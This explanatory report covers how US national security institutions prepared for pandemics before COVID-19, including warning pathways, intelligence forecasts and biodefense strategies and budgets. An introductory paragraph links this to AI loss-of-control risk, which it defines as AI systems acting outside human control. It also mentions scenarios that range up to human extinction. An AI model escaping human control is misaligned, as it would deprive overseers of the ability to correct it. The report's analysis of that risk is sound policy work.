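# Pandemic preparedness in national security institutions before COVID-19, and what its failures imply for AI loss-of-control risk

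## Which institutions handle pandemics as a national security matter?

Pandemic preparedness is the work governments do before a new disease spreads worldwide, including watching for outbreaks, storing medicines and masks, and deciding who will be in charge. In the United States, health agencies do most of this work. Since the 1990s, presidents have also treated epidemics as a matter of national security, so the intelligence agencies, the armed forces and the White House's security staff take part too. By 2020 the country had spent tens of billions of dollars on biodefense, the official term for protection against biological threats of every kind, and its intelligence agencies had publicly warned of a pandemic for twenty years. It was still short of tests, medical supplies and local health staff when COVID-19 arrived, as Undark's *Preparedness Spending Exploded After 9/11. Is That Helping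 Now?* described in April 2020.

The gap between warning and preparation matters outside medicine because governments now hear similar warnings about advanced artificial intelligence. Loss of control means that AI systems act outside human control and that regaining control is hard or impossible. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, found no agreed definition in the literature and sorted the scenarios by severity and persistence, from deviations that people can easily contain to human extinction. For both pandemics and loss of control, experts describe an event whose timing nobody can predict, and officials must decide how much to spend before it happens.

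### How disease entered security policy

On 12 June 1996 President Clinton issued a directive that set the first US national policy on emerging infectious diseases, such as Ebola and drug-resistant tuberculosis. The accompanying White House fact sheet, *Addressing the Threat of Emerging Infectious Diseases* (1996), justified the policy partly by the speed of air travel. Most American cities were within a 36-hour flight of anywhere on earth, less than the incubation period of many infections, so an infected traveller could arrive before feeling ill. Another reason was that terrorists or hostile states might release a germ on purpose.

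Clinton asked the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) to strengthen disease surveillance at home. He assigned research to the National Institutes of Health and diplomacy to the State Department, and he expanded the Defense Department's mission to include disease surveillance worldwide. A standing task force under the CDC and the White House science office was to coordinate the effort. The fact sheet mentions the National Security Council once, in the minor role of making sure that new quarantine recommendations also served counterterrorism.

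On 10 January 2000 the UN Security Council, which is responsible for peace and war, debated AIDS in Africa for more than seven hours. It had never before discussed a health issue as a threat to peace, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Holds Debate on Impact of AIDS on Peace and Security* (2000). US Vice President Al Gore chaired the debate and spoke of "a brand new definition of world security" (*Remarks as Prepared for Delivery by Vice President Al Gore*, 2000). Time's *Addressing Africa's Agony* reported that China and Russia refused to take part, saying the Council was the wrong forum.

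The money came later, in response to anthrax attacks. A week after the attacks of 11 September 2001, someone began posting letters containing anthrax spores to journalists and politicians. Five people died and 17 fell ill. Investigators concluded that Bruce Ivins, a government scientist, acted alone, according to the Department of Justice's *Justice Department and FBI Announce Formal Conclusion of Investigation*. Ivins had died by then, and no court ever tested the finding.

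Clinton had promised an electronic disease surveillance network in 1996, but six months before the anthrax letters, the CDC reported to the Senate that many local health departments had no reliable internet access. One admitted that it left diseases unreported because reporting them meant a long-distance phone call. In January 2002, after the attacks, President George W. Bush approved $2.8 billion for biological, disease and chemical threats, including $940 million for state and local health departments. The budget of the national medical stockpile grew tenfold. Project BioShield, a federal programme to buy vaccines and treatments for agents such as anthrax, followed in 2004 with $5.6 billion over ten years. Experts quoted in Government Executive's *Efforts to prevent bioterror attacks intensify* (2002) said the 2002 increase would probably not have happened without the anthrax attacks. The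 order of events supports them, since official policy already treated epidemics as a national security threat before the attacks but had led to very little spending.

The source of the funds also affected how they were spent. The historian David Rosner told Undark that local departments had hoped to repair their general infrastructure, while federal officials often insisted on projects specific to bioterrorism. In 2005 more than 750 microbiologists complained in an open letter that work on rare agents was taking research money from diseases of greater public health importance. By 2020 Congress had cut the main grant to health departments by about 30 per cent from its peak, and the grant for hospitals by half. Later writers call this pattern, in which money and attention rise after an outbreak and fall once it has passed, the cycle of crisis and complacency.

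### Natural, accidental and deliberate threats

A natural threat is an outbreak that nobody caused on purpose or by mishandling a pathogen, like the influenza of 1918 and 1919, which killed some 50 million people. An accidental threat begins with a mistake, typically one that lets a pathogen escape from a laboratory. A deliberate threat is an attack. Besides the anthrax letters, the United States has had one in modern times, in 1984, when a religious sect in Oregon contaminated ten salad bars with Salmonella.

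In 2006 Congress passed one statute, the Pandemic and All-Hazards Preparedness Act, to cover emergencies "whether deliberate, accidental, or natural", according to the statement of purpose quoted in *Landscape of Push Funding in Antibiotic Research*. Covering them together is practical because the first patient rarely reveals the origin. Hughes and Gerberding (2002), in *Anthrax Bioterrorism*, recount that the 2001 attack was detected because a Florida clinician suspected anthrax in a patient and capable laboratory staff were available. The same clinician and laboratory would have to detect a natural outbreak.

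Deliberate attacks and natural outbreaks later require different responses. An attack has a culprit, so the police and intelligence agencies must investigate. The threat of attack also encourages governments to buy remedies for particular agents, such as anthrax vaccine, which does nothing against a new respiratory virus. Watson and Watson (2017), in *Funding and Organization of US Federal Health Security Programs*, estimated that more than half of the $12.9 billion budgeted for health security in 2017 went to broad work such as medical infrastructure and prevention. The rest went to particular classes of threat, where funding one leaves less for the others.

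### The White House coordinates

The National Security Council (NSC), which Congress created in 1947, is the White House body that coordinates foreign, defence and security policy for the president. The Congressional Research Service's *The National Security Council* (2022) notes that people use the name loosely for the formal meeting of cabinet members, its staff, or the whole process by which the White House settles differences between departments. The statutory members are the president, the vice president and the secretaries of State, Defense, Energy and the Treasury. The health secretary is not a statutory member and attends at the president's invitation.

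For pandemics, the National Security Council's staff matters more than its meeting. The staff is divided into directorates, each led by a senior director and responsible for coordinating the agencies on one subject or region. Many of the staff are career officials on loan from other agencies, and Congress has capped the policy staff at 200. The Belfer Center's *The U.S. National Security Council (NSC)* describes three levels of committees that take up the directorates' work. Policy coordination committees, at the level of assistant secretaries, work through the details. Above them, the Deputies Committee brings together the second-in-command of each department, and the Principals Committee brings together the department heads. Each level sends options up to the next and passes decisions back down, and the president decides whatever the committees have not settled.

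The NSC runs no programmes and has no stocks, laboratories or doctors of its own. This is by design, and the results have been poor when its staff has tried to conduct operations itself. INSS, a research institute of the US military's National Defense University, cites the Iran-Contra affair of the 1980s, in which NSC officials ran secret arms sales. An NSC directorate can notice when two agencies each believe the other is handling a problem, and force a decision.

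Watson and Watson argued in 2017 that health security needs one dedicated leader in the White House. They counted ten federal departments and agencies with a share of the work and found that nobody in government tracked the programmes or their budgets as a whole. But presidents can open, merge and close White House directorates at will, and Congress has little say, which is why the office for pandemics has not existed continuously. Since December 2022 the law has also required a separate White House body, the Office of Pandemic Preparedness and Response Policy (OPPR). *Key Global Health Positions and Officials in the U.S. Government*, a tracker by the health policy research organisation KFF, listed Sara Brenner as OPPR's director in 2026 and showed the post of US Coordinator for Global Health Security as vacant.

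### The intelligence agencies watch

Most intelligence on disease comes from the National Center for Medical Intelligence (NCMI), a unit of the Defense Intelligence Agency. It began as a service for the armed forces, but the agency's *U.S. Dedicates National Center for Medical Intelligence* (2008) announced a wider mission that included protecting health at home. Its charter, the Department of Defense's *National Center for Medical Intelligence (NCMI)* (2009), defines its field as worldwide health threats, from infectious disease and environmental hazards to foreign hospitals and biotechnology. Its analysts may use every kind of source, including secret ones. The centre advises policymakers and planners, not the public. Its director said in the American Forces Press Service's *Medical Intelligence Center Monitors Health Threats* that the job was to tell them what his staff believed was going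 to happen.

NCMI is part of the Pentagon, and its director reports to the head of the Defense Intelligence Agency. The health department is outside the intelligence community, although it has a small intelligence office. The people who gather intelligence on an outbreak therefore work in a separate chain of command from those who would have to treat it.

### The health agencies act, with FEMA behind them

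The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) leads the federal response to a public health emergency. FEMA (2020) traces that role to a presidential directive on domestic incidents, which is based on the 2006 Act and older health law. Within HHS, the CDC detects and investigates outbreaks and supports state and local health departments, which do most of the direct work. The office of the assistant secretary for preparedness and response (ASPR), also within HHS, handles emergency planning and supplies.

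ASPR also runs the Strategic National Stockpile, the federal reserve of medicines, masks and other medical supplies for emergencies. Congress created it in 1999 as a pharmaceutical stockpile, mainly to prepare for terrorism, and the Council on Foreign Relations notes that it was meant to supplement state and local supplies. The CDC ran it until 1 October 2018, the planned transfer date that HHS (2018) gave Congress. A governor usually requests the supplies, which are free to the recipient and should start to arrive within 12 hours. Before COVID-19 the stockpile held about $8 billion of goods, according to the Congressional Research Service.

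The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, is best known for responding to hurricanes. It has logistics capacity and long experience working with governors. The 2018 federal pandemic plan kept HHS in the lead, but in March 2020 the White House put FEMA in charge. FEMA, founded in 1979, had never supported a national pandemic response. It later found that existing plans did not cover this change and that its ability to coordinate had suffered.

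### Strategic warning, tactical warning and receptivity

Intelligence officers distinguish strategic warning from tactical warning. Strategic warning is general, long-range notice that a kind of danger exists, such as the January 2000 intelligence estimate that another influenza pandemic was a matter of time. Tactical warning concerns an actual threat that is developing now. An example would be a message that an unidentified pneumonia is spreading among nurses in a named city.

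The effect of either depends on receptivity, the willingness of decision-makers to listen to a warning and act on it. Jim Danoy, a retired defence intelligence executive, gives an example in *Pandemics, Warning and the Intelligence Community*. President Bush reportedly read *The Great Influenza*, John Barry's history of the 1918 influenza, and called for a national strategy. The book apparently prompted action that years of official assessments had not. But Bush had also lived through the anthrax letters and the 2003 outbreak of SARS, a coronavirus disease, and nobody can cleanly separate their influence from the book's.

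The political scientist Erik Dahl, whose work Danoy draws on, doubts that strategic warning is much use to leaders. He argues that they act on information that is precise and tied to a decision they already face, and general forecasts are neither. Intelligence agencies have traditionally replied that long-range warning is the proper task of national intelligence. Danoy suspects that they present this as a strength because detailed intelligence is hard to get. Preparing for a pandemic takes years, because laboratories and mask factories have to be built and staff trained, and only general warnings arrive early enough for that. When a precise warning comes, the government has to manage with what it already has.

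### One outbreak report on its way to the president

Suppose a hospital in a provincial city abroad admits eleven patients with severe pneumonia in one week. Two of their nurses fall ill, and tests for every familiar cause come back negative. A doctor has to find this strange enough to report. The report goes to the city's health office and then to the national ministry, which is supposed to notify the World Health Organization under the International Health Regulations, the treaty on the spread of disease across borders. An official at any stage can withhold the report out of fear for trade or their own career.

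The CDC does not have to wait for the ministry. Staff at its Global Disease Detection Operations Center read reports, search the internet and collect anecdotes for signs of an outbreak. They call this event-based surveillance, and it might lead them to a local newspaper's item about the nurses within days. Confirming the outbreak is harder because the CDC needs accurate data and access to the area, and it depends on the host government for both. Danoy calls this dependence a key vulnerability.

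An NCMI analyst could investigate the same city using intercepted calls between officials, satellite images of a quarantine or a human source. This intelligence would be collected only if someone had already made disease a collection priority, in competition with missiles and terrorists.

The CDC and NCMI may each have only part of the information about an outbreak. The CDC's information goes up to the health secretary. NCMI's goes up through the Defense Intelligence Agency and perhaps into the President's Daily Brief, an intelligence summary. Danoy writes that it is unclear to anyone outside government how much the two sides tell each other along the way.

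An NSC senior director should receive both halves and call in assistant secretaries from Health, State, Defense and Homeland Security to debate whether to screen travellers, send a team or buy masks. Disputes they cannot settle go to the deputies, then the principals and finally the president. A report can fail to lead to action at any of these stages without anyone deciding to reject it. The NSC may have no directorate for the subject, or the deputies may be occupied with a war. The health department may want to wait for laboratory results that the foreign ministry is withholding. The president may hear the report but not be receptive to it.

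If the president does act, the orders go back down to the agencies. HHS takes the lead, the CDC distributes a test and alerts health departments, and ASPR readies the stockpile while governors work out what to request. Governors can get only what the stockpile already holds. HHS has to order anything more, competing with other governments that are responding to the same outbreak.

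## What did intelligence forecasts say about pandemics before 2020?

Most of the general warnings came from the National Intelligence Council, a group of senior analysts who write long-range assessments for all the US intelligence agencies. In January 2000 the council released an unclassified estimate on infectious disease. Since 1997 it had also published Global Trends, a study of the next fifteen to twenty years issued every four years for the incoming administration. The Director of National Intelligence, who oversees the agencies, has by custom given Congress a public survey of current threats each year since 2006.

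### The estimate of January 2000

The National Intelligence Council's *The Global Infectious Disease Threat and Its Implications for the United States* (2000) contained a forecast for the twenty years to January 2020, the month COVID-19 reached the United States. A military doctor from the Armed Forces Medical Intelligence Center (now NCMI) and an analyst on the council's staff drafted the report.

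The drafters worried mainly about AIDS. They expected it and tuberculosis to cause the overwhelming majority of deaths from infection in developing countries by 2020. For the United States, they named HIV/AIDS, hepatitis C, tuberculosis and more lethal forms of influenza as the most dangerous known diseases. They also cited the US Institute of Medicine's view that the next major threat might be a previously unrecognised pathogen, as HIV had been.

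The drafters wrote that epidemiologists generally agreed the next killer influenza pandemic was "not a question of whether, but when". That line, the one about influenza that best fits 2020, is half of one bullet point between those on tuberculosis and hospital infections. Elsewhere, the drafters judged that acute lower respiratory infections, including influenza, appeared to have peaked.

The council then ranked three scenarios by likelihood. It considered steady progress against disease the least likely. A world with little or no progress, in which AIDS spread through India, China and the former Soviet Union, was more plausible but still unlikely. It thought the most likely course was ten years of deterioration followed by limited improvement, "barring the appearance of a deadly and highly infectious new disease". The council therefore treated a pandemic as an exception to its main forecast.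 It gave no probability for a pandemic, but said many more Americans than usual could die if one occurred.

### From SARS to the "pandemic of 2023"

The first editions of Global Trends contained little about disease. Paul D. Miller, a professor of international affairs at Georgetown University, reviewed the series early in the pandemic in *How the Intelligence Community Predicted COVID-19*, published by The Dispatch. He found no mention of a pandemic in the 1997 edition and one sentence in the 2000 edition, about another epidemic on the scale of AIDS. He dates the council's warnings from 2004 and calls them new for the intelligence agencies, which overlooks the January 2000 estimate. But he plausibly attributes the change in Global Trends to SARS, which had spread from China since the 2000 edition and killed almost one patient in ten.

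The 2004 edition, *Mapping the Global Future*, described what the world might look like in 2020. Its analysts expected a political backlash against globalization. Apart from a major war, which they considered improbable, the only large development they thought might stop globalization altogether was a pandemic, Bloomberg later reported. In the description Miller quotes, travel and trade would halt for an extended period, and governments would spend enormous sums on overwhelmed health services. The analysts feared most for the megacities of Africa and Asia, where health care was poor.

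Miller calls this one of the most accurate predictions in the history of US intelligence, partly because of the year, 2020. But that was the end date of the whole study. The only thing the analysts wrote about timing was that "some experts" thought a pandemic was a matter of time.

The next edition, the National Intelligence Council's *Global Trends 2025* (2008), has a full page on pandemics. It comes late in a chapter on conflict, after discussions of Iran's nuclear programme, competition for energy, al-Qaeda, Afghanistan and Iraq. A two-page table at the front lists what the analysts thought relatively certain and what they thought uncertain. The table includes terrorist attacks with biological weapons but no natural pandemic.

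In 2012 the council prepared for *Global Trends 2030* by holding a workshop, "Pandemics and the End of Globalization", with the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank. According to Miller, the analysts classed a severe pandemic in the finished study as a "black swan", a rare event with extreme consequences. They thought an easily transmissible respiratory pathogen that killed or incapacitated more than one per cent of its victims could cause millions of deaths worldwide within six months. The study also contains two fictional accounts of such a pandemic. In one, the pandemic stalls globalization without ending it. In the other, an analyst looking back from 2030 calls the pandemic the "coup de grace" for many people who had already turned against globalization.

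The fictional analyst adds that the United States, some European countries and China had fared better than poor countries because of their border controls. In the spring of 2020, Miller pointed out that Italy and the United States were doing badly. The 2004 analysts had similarly expected the worst effects in the megacities of the developing world. An American official who read either edition could have concluded that a pandemic would mainly be a foreign disaster with economic consequences at home.

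*Paradox of Progress*, the January 2017 edition, contains the passage that people most often quote as a prediction. In a scenario about countries that isolate themselves, a fictional writer recalls how "the global pandemic of 2023" reduced travel and slowed trade. The story needed a date, and the analysts did not present 2023 as an estimate, although it was only three years off. Outside the fiction, they wrote that weak health systems would make outbreaks harder to detect and manage.

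### How accurate was the 2008 page?

The 2008 page describes an outbreak from the first infections to the death toll, so it can be checked in more detail than the other forecasts. The table compares it with COVID-19.

| Forecast in 2008 | What happened | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| A new, highly transmissible respiratory disease, with no adequate countermeasures | COVID-19 was such a disease | Right |
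| Bird flu such as H5N1 is a likely cause; the SARS coronavirus or another influenza strain is also possible | The cause was a close relative of the SARS virus | Right, but not the leading candidate |
| It probably starts where many people live close to animals, as in parts of China and Southeast Asia | The first known cases were in Wuhan, China; scientists still dispute how the virus reached people | Place right, mechanism unproven |
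| Poor monitoring hides the outbreak, and laboratory confirmation may take weeks | Scientists in China published the genome by 11 January 2020, but officials confirmed spread between people only on 20 January | Partly right |
| Clusters then appear in the towns and cities of Southeast Asia | The largest early outbreaks outside China were in South Korea, Iran and Italy | Wrong |
| Travellers with mild or no symptoms carry it abroad despite travel limits | They did | Right |
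| New waves come every few months | They did, for more than two years | Right |
| People have no effective vaccine and almost no immunity | This held for most of 2020; Western regulators authorised the first vaccines that December | Right at first |
| In the worst case, tens of millions of Americans and hundreds of millions of people worldwide die | Over a million Americans died, and probably more than 15 million people worldwide | Far too high |
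| Tension and conflict become more likely as states try to control movement | States closed borders and competed for supplies, but fought no war over the disease | Partly right |

The analysts predicted the spread of the disease well but its deadliness poorly. They assumed about a third of the world would fall ill. With eight billion people, that is 2.7 billion patients, so even 200 million deaths would mean the disease killed one patient in thirteen. That is close to the death rate of SARS, but for a disease that spreads like influenza. The council did label these figures a worst case, and noted in a footnote that the real numbers would depend on the pathogen.

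COVID-19 was the second pandemic after the forecast appeared. The first, the H1N1 swine flu of 2009, began within months and, according to Miller, may have killed up to 500,000 people. It was an influenza, as the analysts had thought most likely, but doctors first identified it in Mexico and the United States, and it was far milder than the pandemic in the forecast. People who praise the forecast compare it with the 2020 pandemic, which it fits much better.

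### Disease in the annual threat assessments

The intelligence director's annual assessments cover the present and the near future. Miller writes that every one since 2008 has warned of a pandemic, and some of the warnings he quotes are quite practical. In 2010 the director told Congress about gaps in disease surveillance and American dependence on foreign suppliers for many critical medicines. In 2011 he said that an outbreak would probably not stay in one region and that stockpiles of medical supplies would be critical. The 2014 assessment described a possible pandemic that would spread around the world in less than six months and last about two years.

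In 2015, James Clapper, then Director of National Intelligence, told a Senate committee that H7N9, a bird flu, could be far more disruptive than the 1918 influenza if it began to spread easily between people. Stiles, a captain in the US Navy's Medical Service Corps, quotes him as adding that it could bring down governments and disturb alliances.

The warnings of 2017, 2018 and 2019 were more general. According to TIME, intelligence officials said in each of those years that a new strain of influenza could cause a pandemic and that the United States and the world were unprepared. The director, Dan Coats, delivered the 2018 warning to the Senate on 13 February. Coats (2018) cautioned in *Worldwide Threat Assessment of the US Intelligence Community* that the order of topics did not necessarily reflect their importance, and he repeated this a year later.

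The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Worldwide Threat Assessment of the US Intelligence Community* (2019) discusses disease on page 21, after nine global topics: cyberattacks, election interference, weapons of mass destruction, terrorism, counterintelligence, new technologies, space, organised crime, and economics and energy. The tenth topic, "human security", opens with global health, which gets one paragraph and three bullet points. The foreword is mostly about Russia and China and mentions public health only in passing. Even if Director Coats did not intend the order as a ranking, a busy reader would have reached disease after the threats that already had large agencies and budgets.

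Coats and his staff wrote that the United States and the world "will remain vulnerable" to the next influenza pandemic or a large outbreak of another contagious disease, which could cause massive death and disability, damage the world economy and increase requests for American help. They expected outbreaks to become more frequent because of rapid urbanisation, long humanitarian crises, travel, climate change and settlement in previously wild areas. They called recent improvements in global health security "tenuous". Their examples were Ebola in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, stalled progress against malaria, and the return of diphtheria and measles in Venezuela.

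The statement described a vulnerability, so it would have been just as true if 2020 had passed without an outbreak. The paragraph also never mentions a coronavirus. Conger, Femia and Werrell (2020) still quoted it in *Last Year, the U.S. Intelligence Community Warned of a Coronavirus Pandemic*, to persuade readers to take the agencies' climate warnings seriously too. Their organisation, the Center for Climate & Security (2019), had reprinted the same paragraph fourteen months earlier in a collection of official statements on climate change. The paragraph named so many causes and effects that the think tank could use it first as a climate warning and then as a forecast of COVID-19.

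### The assessment that Congress did not hear

Joseph Maguire, the acting director, was due to present the 2020 assessment to the House Intelligence Committee on 12 February. The administration postponed the hearing without explanation. No hearing was held that year, and no public version of the assessment was released. No law required either at the time.

In March, two senior officials who had read the classified draft told TIME that it again described the United States as unprepared for a pandemic, with warnings similar to those of 2019. The director's office declined to comment on the report's status, so the account relies on anonymous sources.

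Critics of President Trump saw the postponement as an attempt to keep bad news from the public. If they were right, the pandemic passage was probably not the reason. The draft also covered North Korea's weapons and Iran's return to nuclear enrichment, and the agencies had openly contradicted the president on North Korea and Russian election interference. A week or more before the planned date, few people in Washington would have expected one general paragraph on disease to cause more embarrassment than those subjects.

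Congress probably lost little information about the general danger, since members could read nearly the same words in the 2019 assessment. But they lost a chance to question the head of US intelligence in public about an outbreak that had already reached the country. His agencies were by then issuing classified warnings about it.

### Did anyone predict COVID-19?

A strict prediction includes an event, a period and a probability. The council named a pandemic and gave a period of fifteen or twenty years, but published no probability in any of the passages above. A statement that a pandemic is a matter of time cannot be shown to be wrong, because one could always come later.

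Long lists of dangers are also likely to include the one that occurs. Besides the pandemic, the 2008 edition of Global Trends raised at least eight other shocks that might come by 2025. Three of them happened:

- Iraq fell back into civil war when the Islamic State seized much of the country in 2014.
- A non-state group used chemical weapons. The 2019 threat assessment lists the Islamic State among recent users.
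- A major power expanded its territory by force, as Russia did in Ukraine.

Five did not:

- Korea did not unify, even as a loose confederation.
- No nuclear arms race broke out among Iran's neighbours.
- Nobody used a nuclear weapon.
- No two states went to war over energy supplies.
- Pakistan did not break up.

Counting the pandemic, four of the nine events on the list occurred. Another reader might draw up the list differently, and the analysts raised several of these events only as possibilities, so not all the misses are errors. For example, they considered nuclear use very unlikely. But they judged Korean unification "likely" by 2025, and they were wrong. An official who had ranked the dangers by how confidently the analysts worded them would have prepared for Korean unification first.

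Anyone could have made a simple estimate from the dates of past pandemics, and it helps show how much the analysts added. The twentieth century had three influenza pandemics, in 1918, 1957 and 1968. If pandemics arrive at random at that rate, the expected number in the seventeen years from the end of 2008 to the end of 2025 is about 0.5, and the chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−0.51), or roughly 40 per cent. This estimate is crude, but unlike the council's forecast, it would have given officials a number to weigh against the other dangers on the list.

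In reply to the complaint about long lists, Miller concedes that one can find an official warning about almost anything. He argues that pandemics are different because the agencies warned of them year after year, under different directors, and in detail. A health official in 2008 could have learned from a single page that a future pandemic would probably be respiratory, that people without symptoms would carry it past border controls, and that there would be no vaccine at the start. These details were useful for planning, however likely a pandemic was.

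The record does not support his claim that the warnings became more specific over time. The most detailed one dates from 2008, and the public assessment of 2019 gave no likely strain, place of origin or estimate of deaths. By then, an official could have read the pandemic paragraph each January without finding anything new to do. Erik Dahl's objection that strategic warning is too general applies much better to the 2019 text than to the 2010 and 2011 advice on foreign drug suppliers and stockpiles.

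*The COVID-19 Factor*, part of the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's 2021 edition of Global Trends, acknowledged that earlier editions had foreseen a pandemic but "lacked a full picture" of how disruptive it would be. The analysts had also misjudged the kind of disruption. In 2004 the council had thought a pandemic might stop globalization, but in 2021 it found that COVID-19 had mostly accelerated changes already under way, such as rising national debt and companies' efforts to buy from a wider range of suppliers.

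## How did security strategies and budgets rank pandemics?

According to the national security law site Lawfare, every administration since Ronald Reagan's has published a National Security Strategy. In it, the president sets out which interests and dangers matter most. The strategy provides no money. To prepare for one of these dangers, an agency also needs an appropriation from Congress, an official with authority over the work, and deadlines. Presidents mentioned epidemics in every strategy from 2002 to 2017, but only the influenza programme of 2005 and 2006 had all three.

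| Document | Goal for natural outbreaks | Lead official | Money | Deadlines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 security strategy | No; epidemics come under aid to poor countries | No | No | No |
| 2004 biodefense directive | No; the goals concern biological weapons | Homeland security secretary, for the response to an attack | No | None in the public version |
| 2005 influenza strategy and 2006 plan | Yes | White House homeland security adviser, with HHS | $7.1 billion requested, about $6.1 billion granted | Yes, for 324 actions |
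| 2006 security strategy | Part of a chapter on globalization | No | Only sums already promised for AIDS and malaria | No |
| 2010 security strategy | Yes, a short passage | No | No | No |
| 2015 security strategy | Yes, global health security | No | No | No |
| 2017 security strategy | Shared with attacks and accidents | No | No | No |
| 2018 biodefense strategy | Shared with attacks and accidents | Health secretary, as chair of a committee | No; a $5 million request failed | Yes, but the White House missed an important one |

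### Disease in the National Security Strategies

President Bush's staff wrote the 2002 strategy in the year after the attacks of 11 September, and in it they treated AIDS, malaria and tuberculosis as obstacles to economic growth in poor countries. The Wilson Center's *New U.S. National Security Strategy Includes Environment, Health Issues* (2006) said that this edition downplayed health and the next restored the emphasis on it.

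The White House's *The National Security Strategy* (2006) covers pandemics near the back, in its tenth chapter, *Engage the Opportunities and Confront the Challenges of Globalization*, along with illicit trade and environmental destruction. Weapons of mass destruction, including biological ones, have the fifth chapter. The strategy calls the problems in the tenth chapter "not traditional national security concerns", but states that they could threaten security if nobody dealt with them. Another chapter justifies concern about disease by comparing it to a weapon, and describes a pandemic as potentially having "WMD-like effects". According to the strategy, measures against biological attack, such as better surveillance and faster vaccine development, would also help against avian influenza.

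President Obama's 2010 National Security Strategy listed pandemics among global challenges, alongside climate change and organised crime. His February 2015 strategy, published while Ebola was still spreading in West Africa, included severe outbreaks in a list of eight top strategic risks. President Trump's December 2017 strategy kept the subject prominent, placing "biothreats and pandemics" under protection of the homeland, the first of its four pillars. It called for containing outbreaks at their source, supporting biomedical research and improving emergency response.

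In these documents, pandemics gained importance for fifteen years under presidents of both parties. Yet five months after the 2017 strategy appeared, the White House folded the NSC directorate responsible for pandemics into other units, so including pandemics in the strategy evidently did little to protect the office.

### The influenza programme of 2005 and 2006

In 2005, a bird flu called H5N1 alarmed the Bush administration. It had infected 18 people in Hong Kong in 1997 and killed six before officials there contained it. It returned in late 2003, infected more than 120 people in Asia, and had reached birds in Europe by the autumn of 2005. Bush recounted this history in a speech at the National Institutes of Health on 1 November 2005 (*Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States*, GovInfo). Scientists could not tell him where or when a pandemic would start, but he could point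 to a specific virus, its death toll and where it had spread. Hurricane Katrina had also embarrassed the federal government two months earlier, which probably made officials more willing to prepare for the next disaster.

The White House (2005) gave the strategy three goals: detect outbreaks anywhere in the world, stockpile vaccines and antiviral drugs while speeding up vaccine production, and be ready to respond at every level of government. In the strategy itself, the White House (2005) warned that a pandemic could kill hundreds of thousands of Americans and cost hundreds of billions of dollars. Ordinary influenza killed about 36,000 Americans a year. The pandemic estimate was below the toll of COVID-19 but high enough to justify a large funding request.

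Bush asked Congress for $7.1 billion on the day of the speech. The largest item, according to Time's *Bush v Bird Flu*, was $2.8 billion to develop cell-culture technology. Manufacturers grew nearly all influenza vaccine in chicken eggs, which takes months and is hard to expand in an emergency. Growing the virus in tanks of cells was expected to be faster. Another $1.5 billion was for the Pentagon and HHS to buy vaccines, and about $1 billion was for antiviral drugs. The administration wanted enough vaccine for 20 million people and enough antivirals for a quarter of the population. The request also included $583 million for planning and preparedness, $100 million of it for states to finish and rehearse their plans.

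Congress appropriated $3.8 billion that December, according to Bush's letter introducing the White House's implementation plan, *National Strategy for Pandemic Influenza*. It added $2.3 billion in June 2006. No pandemic had begun, and few long-range warnings have led to so much funding so quickly.

The plan, released on 3 May 2006, divided the work into 324 actions and assigned them to departments with dates and measures of success. That December the departments published a progress report, *National Strategy For Pandemic Influenza Implementation Plan* (2006), which accounted for every action due in the first six months. By their own count, they completed nearly 90 per cent of the actions due in the first year. The departments had a reason to grade themselves generously, but outsiders could at least see what each had promised.

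The programme also had identifiable leaders. Rajeev Venkayya, a special assistant to the president for biological defense policy, briefed reporters on it. Frances Townsend, Bush's adviser on homeland security and counterterrorism, presented the results after six months, according to the White House's *Implementation of the National Strategy for Pandemic Influenza*. It was less clear who would lead during an actual pandemic. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Pandemic Influenza*, the White House led preparedness, but the Department of Homeland Security would oversee the response and HHS would lead its medical side.

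Much of what the programme bought did not last. Congress had paid for it with emergency money, which it was not obliged to renew. Drugs and vaccines expire, and the government never replaced most of the masks it handed out during the 2009 swine flu pandemic. By 2019 the health department's emergency account included $260 million for pandemic influenza. Regulators licensed the first cell-based influenza vaccine in 2012, but at the end of the decade manufacturers still made most American influenza vaccine in eggs.

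Even a fully maintained programme would have left gaps in 2020, because influenza antivirals and vaccines do not work against a coronavirus. The masks and planning would still have helped. In 2007 the CDC published guidance on closing schools and cancelling gatherings to slow an influenza pandemic, and officials used the same measures against COVID-19. The parts of the programme least specific to influenza had received the least money.

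### One strategy for every biological threat

The influenza programme ran alongside an older directive, *Biodefense for the 21st Century*, which Bush had signed in April 2004 and which dealt with biological weapons in the hands of states and terrorists. The directive divided biodefense into threat awareness, prevention and protection, surveillance and detection, and response and recovery. A classified version contained the instructions to individual agencies. Agencies could use biodefense laboratories against a natural epidemic, but the directive set no goal for natural epidemics.

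The Blue Ribbon Study Panel on Biodefense, a private, bipartisan group of former officials, published *A National Blueprint for Biodefense* in October 2015. Its chairs were Joe Lieberman, a former senator, and Tom Ridge, the first secretary of homeland security. The panel found that no single official was in charge of biodefense. It recommended giving the job to the vice president, who has direct access to the president and outranks the cabinet secretaries whose disputes would need settling. It also called for a single national strategy and a unified budget.

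In December 2016 Congress ordered the departments of Defense, Health, Homeland Security and Agriculture to write the strategy, but it did not put the vice president in charge. The panel, by then renamed the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, examined in *Biodefense in Crisis* (2021) how its proposals would have affected the early response to COVID-19.

The White House issued the National Biodefense Strategy on 18 September 2018. The strategy, the government's main biodefense document, covered natural, accidental and deliberate threats, and finally gave natural outbreaks an equal place beside attacks. It set out five goals and more than 240 activities. The health secretary would chair a steering committee of eight agencies, and the national security adviser would coordinate policy.

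The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, reviewed the strategy's first year in *National Biodefense Strategy* (2020). The report came out on 19 February, when COVID-19 was already in the United States. The auditors approved of the strategy's design. Officials at three of the eight agencies told them that this was the first time the government had listed its biodefense work across all sources of threat and looked for gaps.

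It was unclear how the government would respond once someone found a gap. GAO had concluded in October 2017 that the government had no means of using threat information to set biodefense budgets across agencies, and the new committee had not solved this problem. Officials at four agencies said the committee lacked the authority to decide how agencies should spend their money, and officials at four were reluctant to move funds away from their core missions. Officials at only one agency thought the strategy's governing bodies were well placed to assign new duties.

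White House staff were supposed to approve measures of progress, milestones and each agency's responsibilities by mid-January 2019, 120 days after the strategy's release, but had still not done so in January 2020. Officials at two agencies said the work had lost momentum because of turnover among NSC staff. HHS had asked for $5 million to run the coordination team, but its 2020 appropriation did not include the money. Budget officials told the auditors that the strategy would first influence agencies' requests in the 2022 budget, which covered the year beginning in October 2021. Even if everyone had kept to the timetable, the strategy could not have redirected money through those requests before COVID-19.

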